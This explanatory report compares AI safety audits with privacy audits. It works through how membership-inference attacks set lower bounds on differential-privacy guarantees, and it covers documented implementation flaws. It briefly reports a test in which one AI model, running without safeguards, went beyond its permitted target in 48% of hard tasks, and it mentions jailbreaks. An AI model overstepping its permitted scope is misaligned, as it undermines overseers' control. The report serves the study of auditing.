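# What Empirical Audits Can and Cannot Establish About AI Developers' Safety Guarantees

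## Safety guarantees and what it means to audit one

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish safety claims, which are statements that a system, safeguard or practice meets some standard. In an audit, someone other than the team that made the claim checks it using tests, documents or inspection. Auditing is still new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

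Researchers in a neighbouring field, differential privacy, have been auditing guarantees for longer. They attack systems whose designers promise a precise limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person, to see whether the limit holds. These attacks can show that the promise is false, but they cannot show that it is true, even when they fail.

### What developers claim

Frontier developers are the companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. They make many of their safety claims in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains claims of four quite different kinds. (The two names cover a single model. Fable goes to the general public with extra safeguards, Mythos to vetted users with fewer.)

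One kind of guarantee is a claim that a model lacks some capability, which one convincing demonstration of that capability would refute. Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts whom developers of a novel weapon would need. OpenAI made a similar judgment in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Sol below the "High" level for AI self-improvement and its sister model GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

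Claims about the strength of safeguards assume that the model has a dangerous skill and concern whether a malicious user can get at it. Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being an input that gets a model past its safeguards. This is the result of a search, and it leaves open whether such a jailbreak exists. The decision to release a model relies on a stronger claim, though. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the successor models, says that Fable's "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" allowed the company to offer the model to all users.

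In the September system card, Anthropic also rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends this rating at length. No single test result corresponds to "low", because the rating combines judgments about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the company would catch it misbehaving. A critic can find flaws in any of these judgments without producing a counterexample to the overall rating.

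The last kind is a guarantee about conduct, that the company follows procedure Y. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to evaluating its models regularly against risk thresholds and publishing the findings. An auditor can check much of this from dates and documents. But a developer could keep the promise fully and still release a dangerous model, so the value of a clean result depends on how well the procedure prevents that.

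### What an auditor does and sees

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, both of which are often called testing. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or describing a system or the organisation that runs it, which does not require a specific claim. A benchmark score is an evaluation, and it bears on a safety claim only once someone has decided which scores would be compatible with that claim.

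Their definition of frontier AI auditing covers both activities and requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors need this access because an outsider working from published material can rarely tell the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

Three terms describe how much an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal states or documents. With white-box access, the auditor sees everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

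Real audits fit these categories only loosely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release by sending it requests through an API. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview, so this was grey-box access, though close to black-box. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several versions of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Querying that version is formally black-box testing, but members of the public could not have done it.

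### Differential privacy

Words like "strong" and "low" leave plenty of room to argue about what would count as a breach. Differential privacy leaves very little.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows the status of every patient except one can work out the last patient's status from the exact figure. If 100 of the others have the disease, a figure of 101 means that she has it too. The hospital can protect her by adding random noise, so that the published figure would have been nearly as likely whether or not she had the disease. Differential privacy, defined in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs, and it specifies how close those two likelihoods must be. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta,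 LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau among the organisations that have used it.

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ only in the data of a single individual. Let M be the randomised algorithm that turns a dataset into an output (privacy researchers call it a mechanism). In the form that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

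P(M(D) in A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in A) + δ

The left side is the probability that the output falls in A when the algorithm runs on D. The right side is the corresponding probability for D′, multiplied by e^ε (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance δ. Since D and D′ can be swapped, the limit applies in both directions.

When δ is zero, an ε of 0.2 gives a multiplier of about 1.22, so no result can be more than about 1.22 times as likely with a person's data in the file as without it. An observer who was initially 50% sure that she was in the file could end up at most 55% sure. With ε = 3 the multiplier is about 20, and the same observer could end up 95% sure. Both guarantees are mathematically valid, but the second gives her little protection. Cummings and colleagues remark that many large deployments ended up with parameters that give "little if any meaningful privacy".

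The δ covers rare failures that the multiplier does not, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that published one complete record, chosen at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of one in a million, but it would expose somebody every time it ran.

The hospital can meet the definition with δ = 0 by adding noise to its count from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every b units of distance from the centre. One patient can change the count by at most 1. Moving the centre by 1, from 100 to 101, changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). If b is 1/ε, that factor is e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise makes the published figure less accurate, by 5 patients on average at ε = 0.2 and by a third of a patient at ε = 3.

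Most of the definition's strength comes from the word "every", which appears twice. The guarantee has to hold for the most exposed person in the least favourable dataset, and for the most revealing output. It makes no assumptions about an attacker's prior knowledge or computing power. Further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

The strength of a guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Cummings and colleagues point out that research often assumes one data point per user, but a single user may have many in an online service's usage records. If the guarantee is ε = 0.2 per record, with δ = 0, someone with fifteen records has a weaker guarantee of ε = 3.

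### Membership inference, ceilings and floors

In a membership inference attack, the attacker looks at an output, such as a published table or a trained model, and guesses whether a given record was in the data used to produce it. Two rates describe how well she does. Her true positive rate is how often she answers yes when the record was in the data, and her false positive rate is how often she answers yes when it was not.

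Differential privacy limits this attack almost by definition. Take A to be the set of outputs to which the attacker answers yes, D the dataset with the record and D′ the one without it. Then P(M(D) in A) is her true positive rate, P(M(D′) in A) is her false positive rate, and the inequality becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Because A can be any set, this holds for every attack, including those that nobody has thought of yet. With δ at zero, the highest true positive rates that the guarantee allows are these:

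| False positive rate | ε = 0.2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 10% | 12% | 96% |

The 96% comes from the same inequality with D and D′ swapped, because the version above gives a bound above 100%. At ε = 0.2 the attacker does barely better than guessing, while at ε = 3 she can identify a fifth of the people in the file while wrongly flagging one in a hundred people who aren't in it.

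An auditor reasons in the opposite direction, from an attack's measured success to a lower bound on ε. Suppose a developer claims ε = 0.2 and an attack reaches a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1%, a ratio of 10. If the two measured rates are accurate and δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3 and the claim is false.

If the developer had claimed ε = 3, the same attack would not have refuted the claim. The developer claims an upper bound on the leakage, while the attack establishes only a lower bound, in this case 2.3. Better attacks can raise the lower bound, but no attack can lower or confirm the upper bound. The audit gives the same result whether the true value is 2.5, in which case the developer is right, or 8, in which case the attack was weak. For this reason, Cummings and colleagues warn that the failure rate of one attack does not show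 how the system would fare against others.

Tests of AI systems also produce floors. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement in the situations OpenAI built, but the 0% result does not by itself establish a ceiling on what the model will do in other situations.

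### The missing proof

Privacy is a useful comparison for AI safety. In both fields, a developer claims a limit on what any attacker can get out of a system, and an auditor who plays the attacker can try only a few of the possible attacks. In privacy, that limit is a number with an agreed meaning, so researchers can work out exactly what an audit has and has not established.

The main difference between privacy claims and most AI safety claims is that privacy claims come with a proof. The hospital's ceiling follows from the few lines about Laplace noise, whether or not anyone audits the system. An audit checks whether the software that runs matches the algorithm in the proof. Often it doesn't. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations.

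Nobody has a comparable proof that "the risk is low" or "the safeguards are strong". Developers offer arguments, some of them long and careful, and an outside reviewer has to judge whether they are persuasive. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk could still be very low. An audit has to do much more when there is no proof behind the claim. In privacy, failed attacks supplement a theorem, whereas in AI safety they are often a large part of the evidence for the claimed upper bound on risk. Even in privacy, failed attacks alone cannot establish an upper bound.

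As of December 2026, outside groups such as METR and SecureBio test leading models before release, and Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow rapidly. It is becoming harder to argue that models are safe because their capabilities are limited, since OpenAI now rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported. The case for safety therefore depends more on safeguards, which an auditor can break but cannot prove sound.

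## How a privacy audit turns an attack into a measured bound

The lower bound that an attack sets on ε is valid only if the attack's true and false positive rates are accurate, and getting them right is most of the work in a privacy audit. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) sets out a procedure for getting accurate rates with trained models. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) uses that procedure to show that a published guarantee was false.

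### The claim

The guarantee came from *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, in which Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) proposed a new training method, gave a proof that it was private and released their code.

At each step of training a neural network, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are). The usual private version of this training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient, shrinking it if it is longer than a set limit, and then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

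The right amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the quantity that receives the noise. For the hospital's patient count, the sensitivity was 1. Stevens and colleagues moved the clipping inside the network, where their program clips each layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal coming back to that layer to length C₂. They proved that one example can then change the layer's gradient by at most C₁ × C₂.

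Stevens and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy at ε = 0.07 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The best earlier result in their comparison was 98.1% at ε = 2.93. Tramèr and colleagues ran the released code with the settings Stevens and colleagues had listed as most accurate, for which the guarantee was ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Since e^0.21 is about 1.23, no attack on these models should have a true positive rate more than 1.23 times its false positive rate, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

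### Running the attack

The guarantee is about probabilities, and one trained model is a single random draw, so the auditor trains many models, with fresh noise each time, on each of two datasets that differ in one record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game. An adversary chooses the datasets, a challenger runs the algorithm, and the adversary tries to tell from each output which dataset was used. An auditor who has the code can play both parts.

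Tramèr and colleagues used the 60,000 MNIST training images as one dataset and added a single image to make the other. An auditor can choose any record to insert, and a good choice, or "canary", has a detectable effect on the model that an ordinary record would not have. Their canary was a mislabeled image from MNIST's separate test set. A model trained without this image will usually predict a different label and so have a high loss on it, while training on the image lowers the loss a little.

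To pick the image, they tried the first 25 in the test set, training 1,000 models with each and another 1,000 with none of them. They kept the image that gave the largest lower bound on ε and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner to try to make it more distinctive.

The choice of canary can greatly change the result. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a system that produces synthetic text. A server proposes candidate texts, and users' devices vote for the ones closest to their own records. The system adds noise to the vote counts, and its theoretical ε was 1.695 in the main experiments. When the canary was a real Yelp reviewer, the best attack gave a lower bound of 0.56 on ε. When the canary was an invented user whose records were random strings, the bound rose to 1.11.

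The auditor also needs a way to score each model. Tramèr and colleagues used only the model's loss on the canary, and guessed that the canary had been in the training data if the loss was below a threshold. To set the threshold, they trained 2,000 more models, half on each dataset, and tried every possible value. The ratio of true to false positive rates was highest at a loss of 2.64.

They then discarded the models from these preliminary stages and trained 200,000 new ones, 100,000 on each dataset. The loss fell below 2.64 for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary (the true positives) and for 174 of those trained without it (the false positives).

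### From counts to confidence limits

Rearranging the inequality that links the true positive rate (TPR) to the false positive rate (FPR) gives the auditor's formula:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses raising e to a power. The formula holds for the attack's true rates, but the auditor has only counts from a limited number of runs. Using rates calculated directly from those counts can give absurd results.

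Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on each dataset and the attack flags just one of the 2,000, correctly. The measured true positive rate is 0.1% and the measured false positive rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such a result is fragile. If the auditor trained one more model on each dataset, the attack could miss one and falsely flag the other. The two rates would then be equal, and the lower bound on ε would drop from infinity to zero.

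Auditors deal with this by replacing each measured rate with a pessimistic limit. They take the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are reasonably compatible with the counts. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit. If x of n models trained without the canary are false positives, the upper limit on the false positive rate is the value p at which a count of x or fewer would have only a small probability γ. This is a quantile of the beta distribution:

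upper limit = Beta⁻¹(1 − γ; x + 1, n − x)

The lower limit on the true positive rate works the same way in the other direction. These limits come from the exact binomial distribution of the counts, because a bell-curve approximation is unreliable when a count is close to zero.

To get 99% confidence overall, Jagielski and colleagues allow each of the two limits a 0.5% chance of being wrong. With the single lucky hit, the lower limit on the true positive rate is then about 0.0005%, and the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.53%. Because the false positive limit is about a thousand times the true positive limit, the audit has not shown any privacy leakage.

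The confidence limits also cap the lower bound on ε that a perfect attack can establish. If an attack identifies all 500 models that saw the canary and raises no false alarms on 500 that didn't, the upper limit on the false positive rate solves (1 − p)^500 = 0.005, which gives p of about 1.05%. The lower limit on the true positive rate is 98.95%. The ratio of the true positive limit to the false positive limit is about 94, so the lower bound on ε is ln 94, or about 4.54. The true ε might be far higher, but 500 models on each side are too few to establish that.

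A 99% confidence level means that if auditors repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 1% of their bounds would exceed the true ε. Jagielski and colleagues stress that this guarantee depends only on the randomness of the runs, not on a model of the data or the algorithm.

### The arithmetic of the audit

Tramèr and colleagues demanded far more than 99%. They set their limits so that the probability of either being wrong was below 10⁻¹⁰.

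| | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Count in 100,000 models | 4,922 | 174 |
| Measured rate | 4.922% | 0.174% |
| Confidence limit | above 4.491% | below 0.274% |

Putting the limits into the formula gives

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.39 > 2.79

The claimed value was 0.21. Using the measured rates instead of the limits would have given 3.34, so the extra caution lowered the bound by about 0.55. If the claim had been true, a false positive rate of 0.274% would have allowed a true positive rate of at most 0.34%, or about 340 models in 100,000, but the attack found 4,922.

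By everyday standards this was a poor attack. It missed 95% of the models that had seen the canary, and over all 200,000 models it guessed correctly only 52.4% of the time. A guarantee of ε = 0.21 allows up to about 55%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong. What refuted the claim was how rarely the attack flagged a model wrongly. (Swapping the two datasets gives a second formula, which uses true and false negatives, and Aketi and colleagues report whichever bound is larger. Here the second formula gives only about 0.04.)

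Tramèr and colleagues call their number of models "absurd" and say that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. A rough calculation supports this. With 500 models on each dataset and the same rates, the expected counts would be about 25 true positives and one false positive. The lower limit on the true positive rate would then be roughly 2.8% and the upper limit on the false positive rate roughly 1.5%, so ε would have to be at least 0.6, still well above the claimed 0.21. Training 1,000 of these small models takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, not counting the 28,000 used to choose the canary and the threshold. Even 1,000 training runs are impractical for large models, so researchers have developed methods that need only one.

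### Why the result is hard to dispute

Tramèr and colleagues trained every model themselves, so they knew which training sets included the canary and could check whether each guess was right. The claim was a specific number, 0.21, which the measured lower bound of 2.79 clearly contradicted. The claim also covered every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a single pair was enough to refute it. One of the two datasets they used was the ordinary MNIST training set, so the pair was not far-fetched.

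They also didn't have to justify the attack. They say their way of building the canary has "no theoretical justification", but the confidence limits hold whatever the reason for the attack's success. Aketi and colleagues score their outputs with a much more elaborate rule, which treats the noise and the other users' votes as if they followed a bell curve. If that approximation is poor, their attack will be weaker than it could have been, but the bound will still be valid.

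### How a refutation can go wrong

The most common mistake is to choose the threshold on the same runs that supply the counts. Some thresholds do well by chance in any finite set of runs, so reporting the best one tends to inflate the bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by simulating an algorithm with a known privacy level and auditing it 10,000 times at each of several settings. The bounds had a nominal error rate of 5%, but when the auditor picked the best threshold afterwards, up to 19.4% of them exceeded the true value. At that rate, nearly one audit in five would wrongly report a violation in a correct program. The error rate rose with the number of runs. In the setting with the highest error rate, it was 1.8% with 100 runs on each dataset, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

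Dorseuil and colleagues then recomputed the results of six earlier papers. Jagielski and colleagues had used separate runs to choose the threshold, but the other five papers had used the same runs to choose the threshold and compute the bound. For those five, valid methods gave bounds between 5% and 93% lower, partly because these methods are overcautious. The error had attracted little attention because most audits produce bounds so far below the claimed ε that even an inflated bound raises no suspicion.

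The simplest remedy is to use separate runs. An auditor can also fix a list of m thresholds in advance and divide the permitted error among them, which loosens each limit but lets the auditor choose any threshold on the list at the end. The same reasoning applies to canaries. Aketi and colleagues tested five for each attack, so they divided their permitted error of 5% among the five, and then divided each share among the four limits that each canary required. But they did not divide it among their eight attack designs, so the confidence in the largest of the eight results is slightly lower than the stated 95%. Even if Tramèr and colleagues had tried 1,000 thresholds fixed in advance on the final runs, their probability of error would have risen only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷.

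An auditor can also misread the claim. Some guarantees define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one. As Annamalai and colleagues explain, a replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so an algorithm with ε = 0.21 for additions and removals may have an ε of up to about 0.42 for replacements. An auditor who replaced a record and measured 0.4 would be wrong to announce a violation. Similarly, Jagielski and colleagues inserted up to eight copies of their canary, but the guarantee covers only one, so they had to divide the logarithm by the number of copies. Neither issue explains why Tramèr and colleagues found a bound 13 times the claimed 0.21, since they added one record.

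A guarantee may also describe a slightly different algorithm from the one in the program. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published guarantees cover the noisy sum of gradients, whereas the programs then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. Dividing by a fixed number would be harmless, but these divisors depend on the number of records, which differs between neighbouring datasets when one has an extra record. If an auditor finds more leakage in such a program than the guarantee allows, the guarantee does not hold for the program, but the theorem about the noisy sum may still be correct. Conversely, finding no violation in a version without the division does not show that the guarantee holds for versions with it. The paper notes that several earlier audits tested a version without the division and found no violation,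 which leaves the versions with it untested.

Finally, the auditor's own software may be faulty. The Clopper-Pearson limits assume independent runs, so if a script reuses its random seeds, 100,000 models may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. If the models with the canary also differ in some other way, such as the version of the training library, the attack may be detecting that difference. A useful check is to run the whole audit with the same dataset on both sides, which should almost never give a bound above zero. For the opposite check, Jagielski and colleagues switched off the noise and gave every model the same starting weights. Their attack then gave a bound of 4.54, the highest possible with 500 runs on each side.

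### Finding the bug

The best protection against a false alarm is to find the fault in the audited code, and Tramèr and colleagues found it. The program averaged the loss over each batch, which divided every example's error signal by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping. After clipping, one example could still change a layer's gradient by up to C₁ × C₂, which was 0.01 at the audited settings. But the code set the sensitivity to 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, as if the division came after the clipping, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise required.

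The audit refuted the guarantee for the code but not the proof, since the theorem correctly gives the sensitivity as C₁ × C₂. In the accounting that Stevens and colleagues use, privacy loss grows with the square of the sensitivity, so the true loss was nearly 17 million times the stated one. Redoing their calculation with the correct sensitivity gives an ε of more than 10,000, which guarantees no protection. The true ε for the released code lies between that upper bound and the lower bound of 2.79 that one simple attack established. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theory. Tramèr and colleagues report that the models are significantly less accurate with the correct amount of noise.

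A test requiring much less computation would have caught the error. The gradient of a whole batch should never be longer than the batch size times the sensitivity, but in the released code it was. The attack could not locate the error because it used only the finished models. The grey-box tool that Cebere and colleagues built for their audit of privacy libraries is designed to locate such faults. It records a run of the program on one dataset, replays it on a neighbouring one with the same random numbers, and compares the change in internal quantities to the sensitivity declared in the code. This takes two runs instead of the attack's thousand, but the auditor needs access to the program's internals.

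## Privacy guarantees that audits have shown to be false

The backpropagation-clipping code was a research prototype, but auditors have found comparable problems in much more widely used software, including Apple's operating systems and the open-source libraries that developers use for private analysis and training. Most of these auditors started by reading the code or comparing the program with the proof, not by running an attack as Tramèr and colleagues did.

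### Apple's undisclosed settings

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some usage data, such as which emojis people type, under local differential privacy. "Local" means that the device adds noise to the data before sending it, so users do not have to trust the company with the raw data. Apple did not publish its ε. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several academics asked for details but did not get them.

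Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the privacy loss from the software Apple had shipped. The settings were in configuration files that anyone could open. The team decompiled the program to see how it used them, and traced it with a debugger while typing emojis and made-up words. They also changed the privacy setting and checked that the noise changed accordingly.

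Each item that a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is ordinary in the research literature. But privacy losses add up, so a user's protection also depends on how many items the device may send. In macOS 10.12.3 the limits were these:

| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
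| Total | | | 16 |

An ε of 16 allows a multiplier of nearly 9 million. Apple renewed the allowance every day and let unused amounts carry over, so the permitted total was 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in. In practice, the maximum was 6 a day on macOS 10.12.3, which did not seem to collect links yet, and 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1. These figures are upper limits calculated from the settings, and nobody showed that Apple had learned that much about anyone. Apple also sent the reports without user or device identifiers, and Tang and colleagues leave open how much that helps.

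Apple had not stated a figure for privacy loss, so the audit did not refute one. It showed that the phrase "differential privacy" guarantees little without such a figure. An attack on a single submitted emoji would have found no problem, because the noise on each item matched its setting. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its code and its rate of privacy loss. In a test version of iOS 11, they found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

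### Proofs that assume a different sampling method

Each step of DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, uses one batch of records. This helps privacy, because a record affects only the steps whose batches contain it, and an observer doesn't know which steps those are. The privacy proof accounts for this uncertainty, so the program can add less noise. How much less depends on how the program chooses its batches.

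The usual proof assumes Poisson subsampling, in which the program includes each record at every step independently with a fixed probability. Batch sizes therefore vary, and a record may appear several times in one pass through the data or not at all. Most programs instead shuffle the records, split them into equal batches and work through them. Shuffling is faster, because Poisson subsampling has to fetch scattered records from a dataset that may not fit in memory, and training software runs best on batches of constant size.

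Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, disclosed that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Others also shuffled but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling as if it applied to their programs.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much difference the substitution can make. For one pass of 10,000 steps with little noise, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson subsampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the records in a fixed order, with no shuffling at all, gives about 11.0, so shuffling provided almost no protection in this case. With 2.6 times as much noise, the two values are below 0.031 and above 0.26. (Shuffling isn't always worse. If one fixes a large enough ε and compares the δ values, shuffling comes out ahead.)

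The equal batches cause the problem. Suppose each batch holds 100 records. The target's record contributes +1 to its batch total, or 0 if it has been blanked out, and every other record contributes −1. Before noise is added, the target's batch totals −98 or −99, and every other batch totals −100. An observer who sees a total near −100 learns that the batch holds only other people's records, so the target must be in another batch. Under Poisson subsampling, the program draws each batch independently, so an observer can't use one batch to infer who is in the next.

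This calculation covers a single pass and a mathematical simplification of training. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, looked at settings that researchers had actually used. They took 101 combinations of noise, steps and passes from two papers, one by De and colleagues on image classifiers and one by Li and colleagues on language models. They then ran a simplified version of the training ten million times for each combination, with an attacker who could choose every record's gradient. In two thirds of the settings the leakage was substantially above the guarantee. The largest gap for each dataset was as follows:

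| Training data | Claimed ε | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because Annamalai and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same runs they used for the counts, which tends to inflate a bound. The larger gaps have independent support, since the audit estimates reached but did not exceed the lower bound for shuffling where Chua and colleagues had calculated one.

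Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs, with attackers who saw the noisy gradient at every step. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a claimed ε of 1. An attacker who controlled the canary's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches got a lower bound of about 3.5 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The attacker auditors normally assume, who controls only the canary's gradient, did not get a bound above the claimed value in any setting. That attack gives nearly exact results for Poisson subsampling, which the proof assumes. An auditor who chose it for that reason would have found no violation, even though the program sampled its batches differently.

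De and colleagues said in their paper that they shuffled their data. Li and colleagues did not mention shuffling, but Annamalai and colleagues read the code and found that it loaded data with a standard tool that shuffles by default. Annamalai and colleagues then searched public code for a worse mistake, in which the program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. They found it in 290 files, 2.6% of those they compared, and all 290 were related to training without privacy. In private training with a claimed ε of 0.1, that mistake raised the measured leakage to 1.0.

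The mismatch is still common. Opacus, Meta's library for private training, offers Poisson subsampling, and TensorFlow Privacy states that its calculation assumes this sampling. But *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reported no known use of Poisson subsampling in private training on massive datasets. In January, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still described shuffling as the standard choice in practice, and in August *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) said the same of large-scale implementations.

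### Recording and replaying a program

Ordinary programming mistakes can also make the code differ from the algorithm that was proved private. To find them, Cebere and colleagues relied on a property that every correct private program should have. A few functions, such as the one that adds Laplace noise, take private data as input. Everything else, including which functions run and with what settings, must depend only on public information and those functions' noisy outputs.

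Their tool checks this by running the program twice. In the first run, on dataset D, it logs every call to a noise-adding function, including the settings, input, output and state of the random number generator. In the second run, on a neighbouring dataset D′, it logs the new inputs but returns the outputs from the first run, so the rest of the program receives the same noisy values and random numbers both times. If the program still makes a different sequence of calls, or if a value that the developer has marked as public changes, then raw data has reached a part of the program that should not have access to it.

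The tool also measures how much each input changed between the runs. Cebere and colleagues demonstrate this on a short program that counts records, doubles the count and adds enough noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records in D and four in D′, the inputs to the noise function are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the program adds half the noise it needs, and the tool identifies the faulty call.

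If an auditor doesn't trust the noise function itself, the tool runs the function many times on the two logged inputs and estimates its privacy loss statistically. This is still a black-box attack, but attacking one small component takes far less computation than attacking the whole program.

Eight of the 12 libraries turned out to have faults. These are some of them:

| Library | Fault | Effect |
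|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips extreme values, then computes from the unclipped data | One extreme record can change the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib (IBM) | Ignores the upper limit of a variable's range when setting the noise | Too little noise, possibly none |
| Synthcity | Uses a formula that gives zero noise at some settings | Exact values come out |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy analyses and counts the privacy loss of one | True ε can be twice the reported one |
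| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the private data | One unusual record changes the range |
| Private-PGM | Sets the sensitivity of one algorithm too low | Too little noise |

The original research code for Private-PGM had the right sensitivity, 4. The error seems to have been introduced when programmers moved the algorithm into the library, so checking the paper or its original code would not have revealed it. One of the faults, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the program overstate its privacy loss, which reduces accuracy but exposes nobody's data. Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each implementation at the first bug, so there may well be more.

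The researchers gave the maintainers 60 days to fix the flaws before publication. Their February 2026 paper reports no fixes, but they promise an update on the outcome. One flaw, in Opacus, resembled a still-unfixed problem that a user had reported more than two years earlier.

### The 2026 correction

The flaw in Opacus is that it divides the noisy sum of gradients by a batch size that depends on the number of records, a step the standard theorem leaves out. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues traced this step to the original DP-SGD algorithm and worked out the guarantee for the sum after division.

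Dividing the sum also shrinks the noise in it. If the sampling probability is q, the divisor is 4q for a dataset of four records and 5q for five, so a fifth record makes the noise 20% narrower. A gradient contains one number for every weight in the model, each with its own noise, so an observer can use all of them to estimate the noise's width. With 100 numbers, the estimate is accurate to within about 7%, which is usually enough to notice a 20% change. In the corrected analysis, the guarantee for the divided sum gets weaker as the number of weights grows, whereas the guarantee for the sum itself does not depend on that number.

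The correction applies to guarantees in which neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. Wang and colleagues prove that leakage can exceed the old limit when every step uses the whole dataset. For smaller batches, their new, weaker guarantee may be too pessimistic. In that case, the program may leak no more than claimed, even though the old proof doesn't cover it.

Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods by attacking them, and in all four a single training step leaked more than the old guarantee allows. For three of the methods, they used a version of Opacus that matched the published description instead of the version the projects had used. The attack needs too much computation to run on large datasets, so they used datasets of four and five images. A guarantee for all datasets has to hold for ones this small, but useful models are trained on far more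 images. With 60,000 images, adding one record narrows the noise by less than 0.002%. At that size, the corrected guarantee for three of the methods is still noticeably weaker than the claimed one, but no attack has confirmed the difference.

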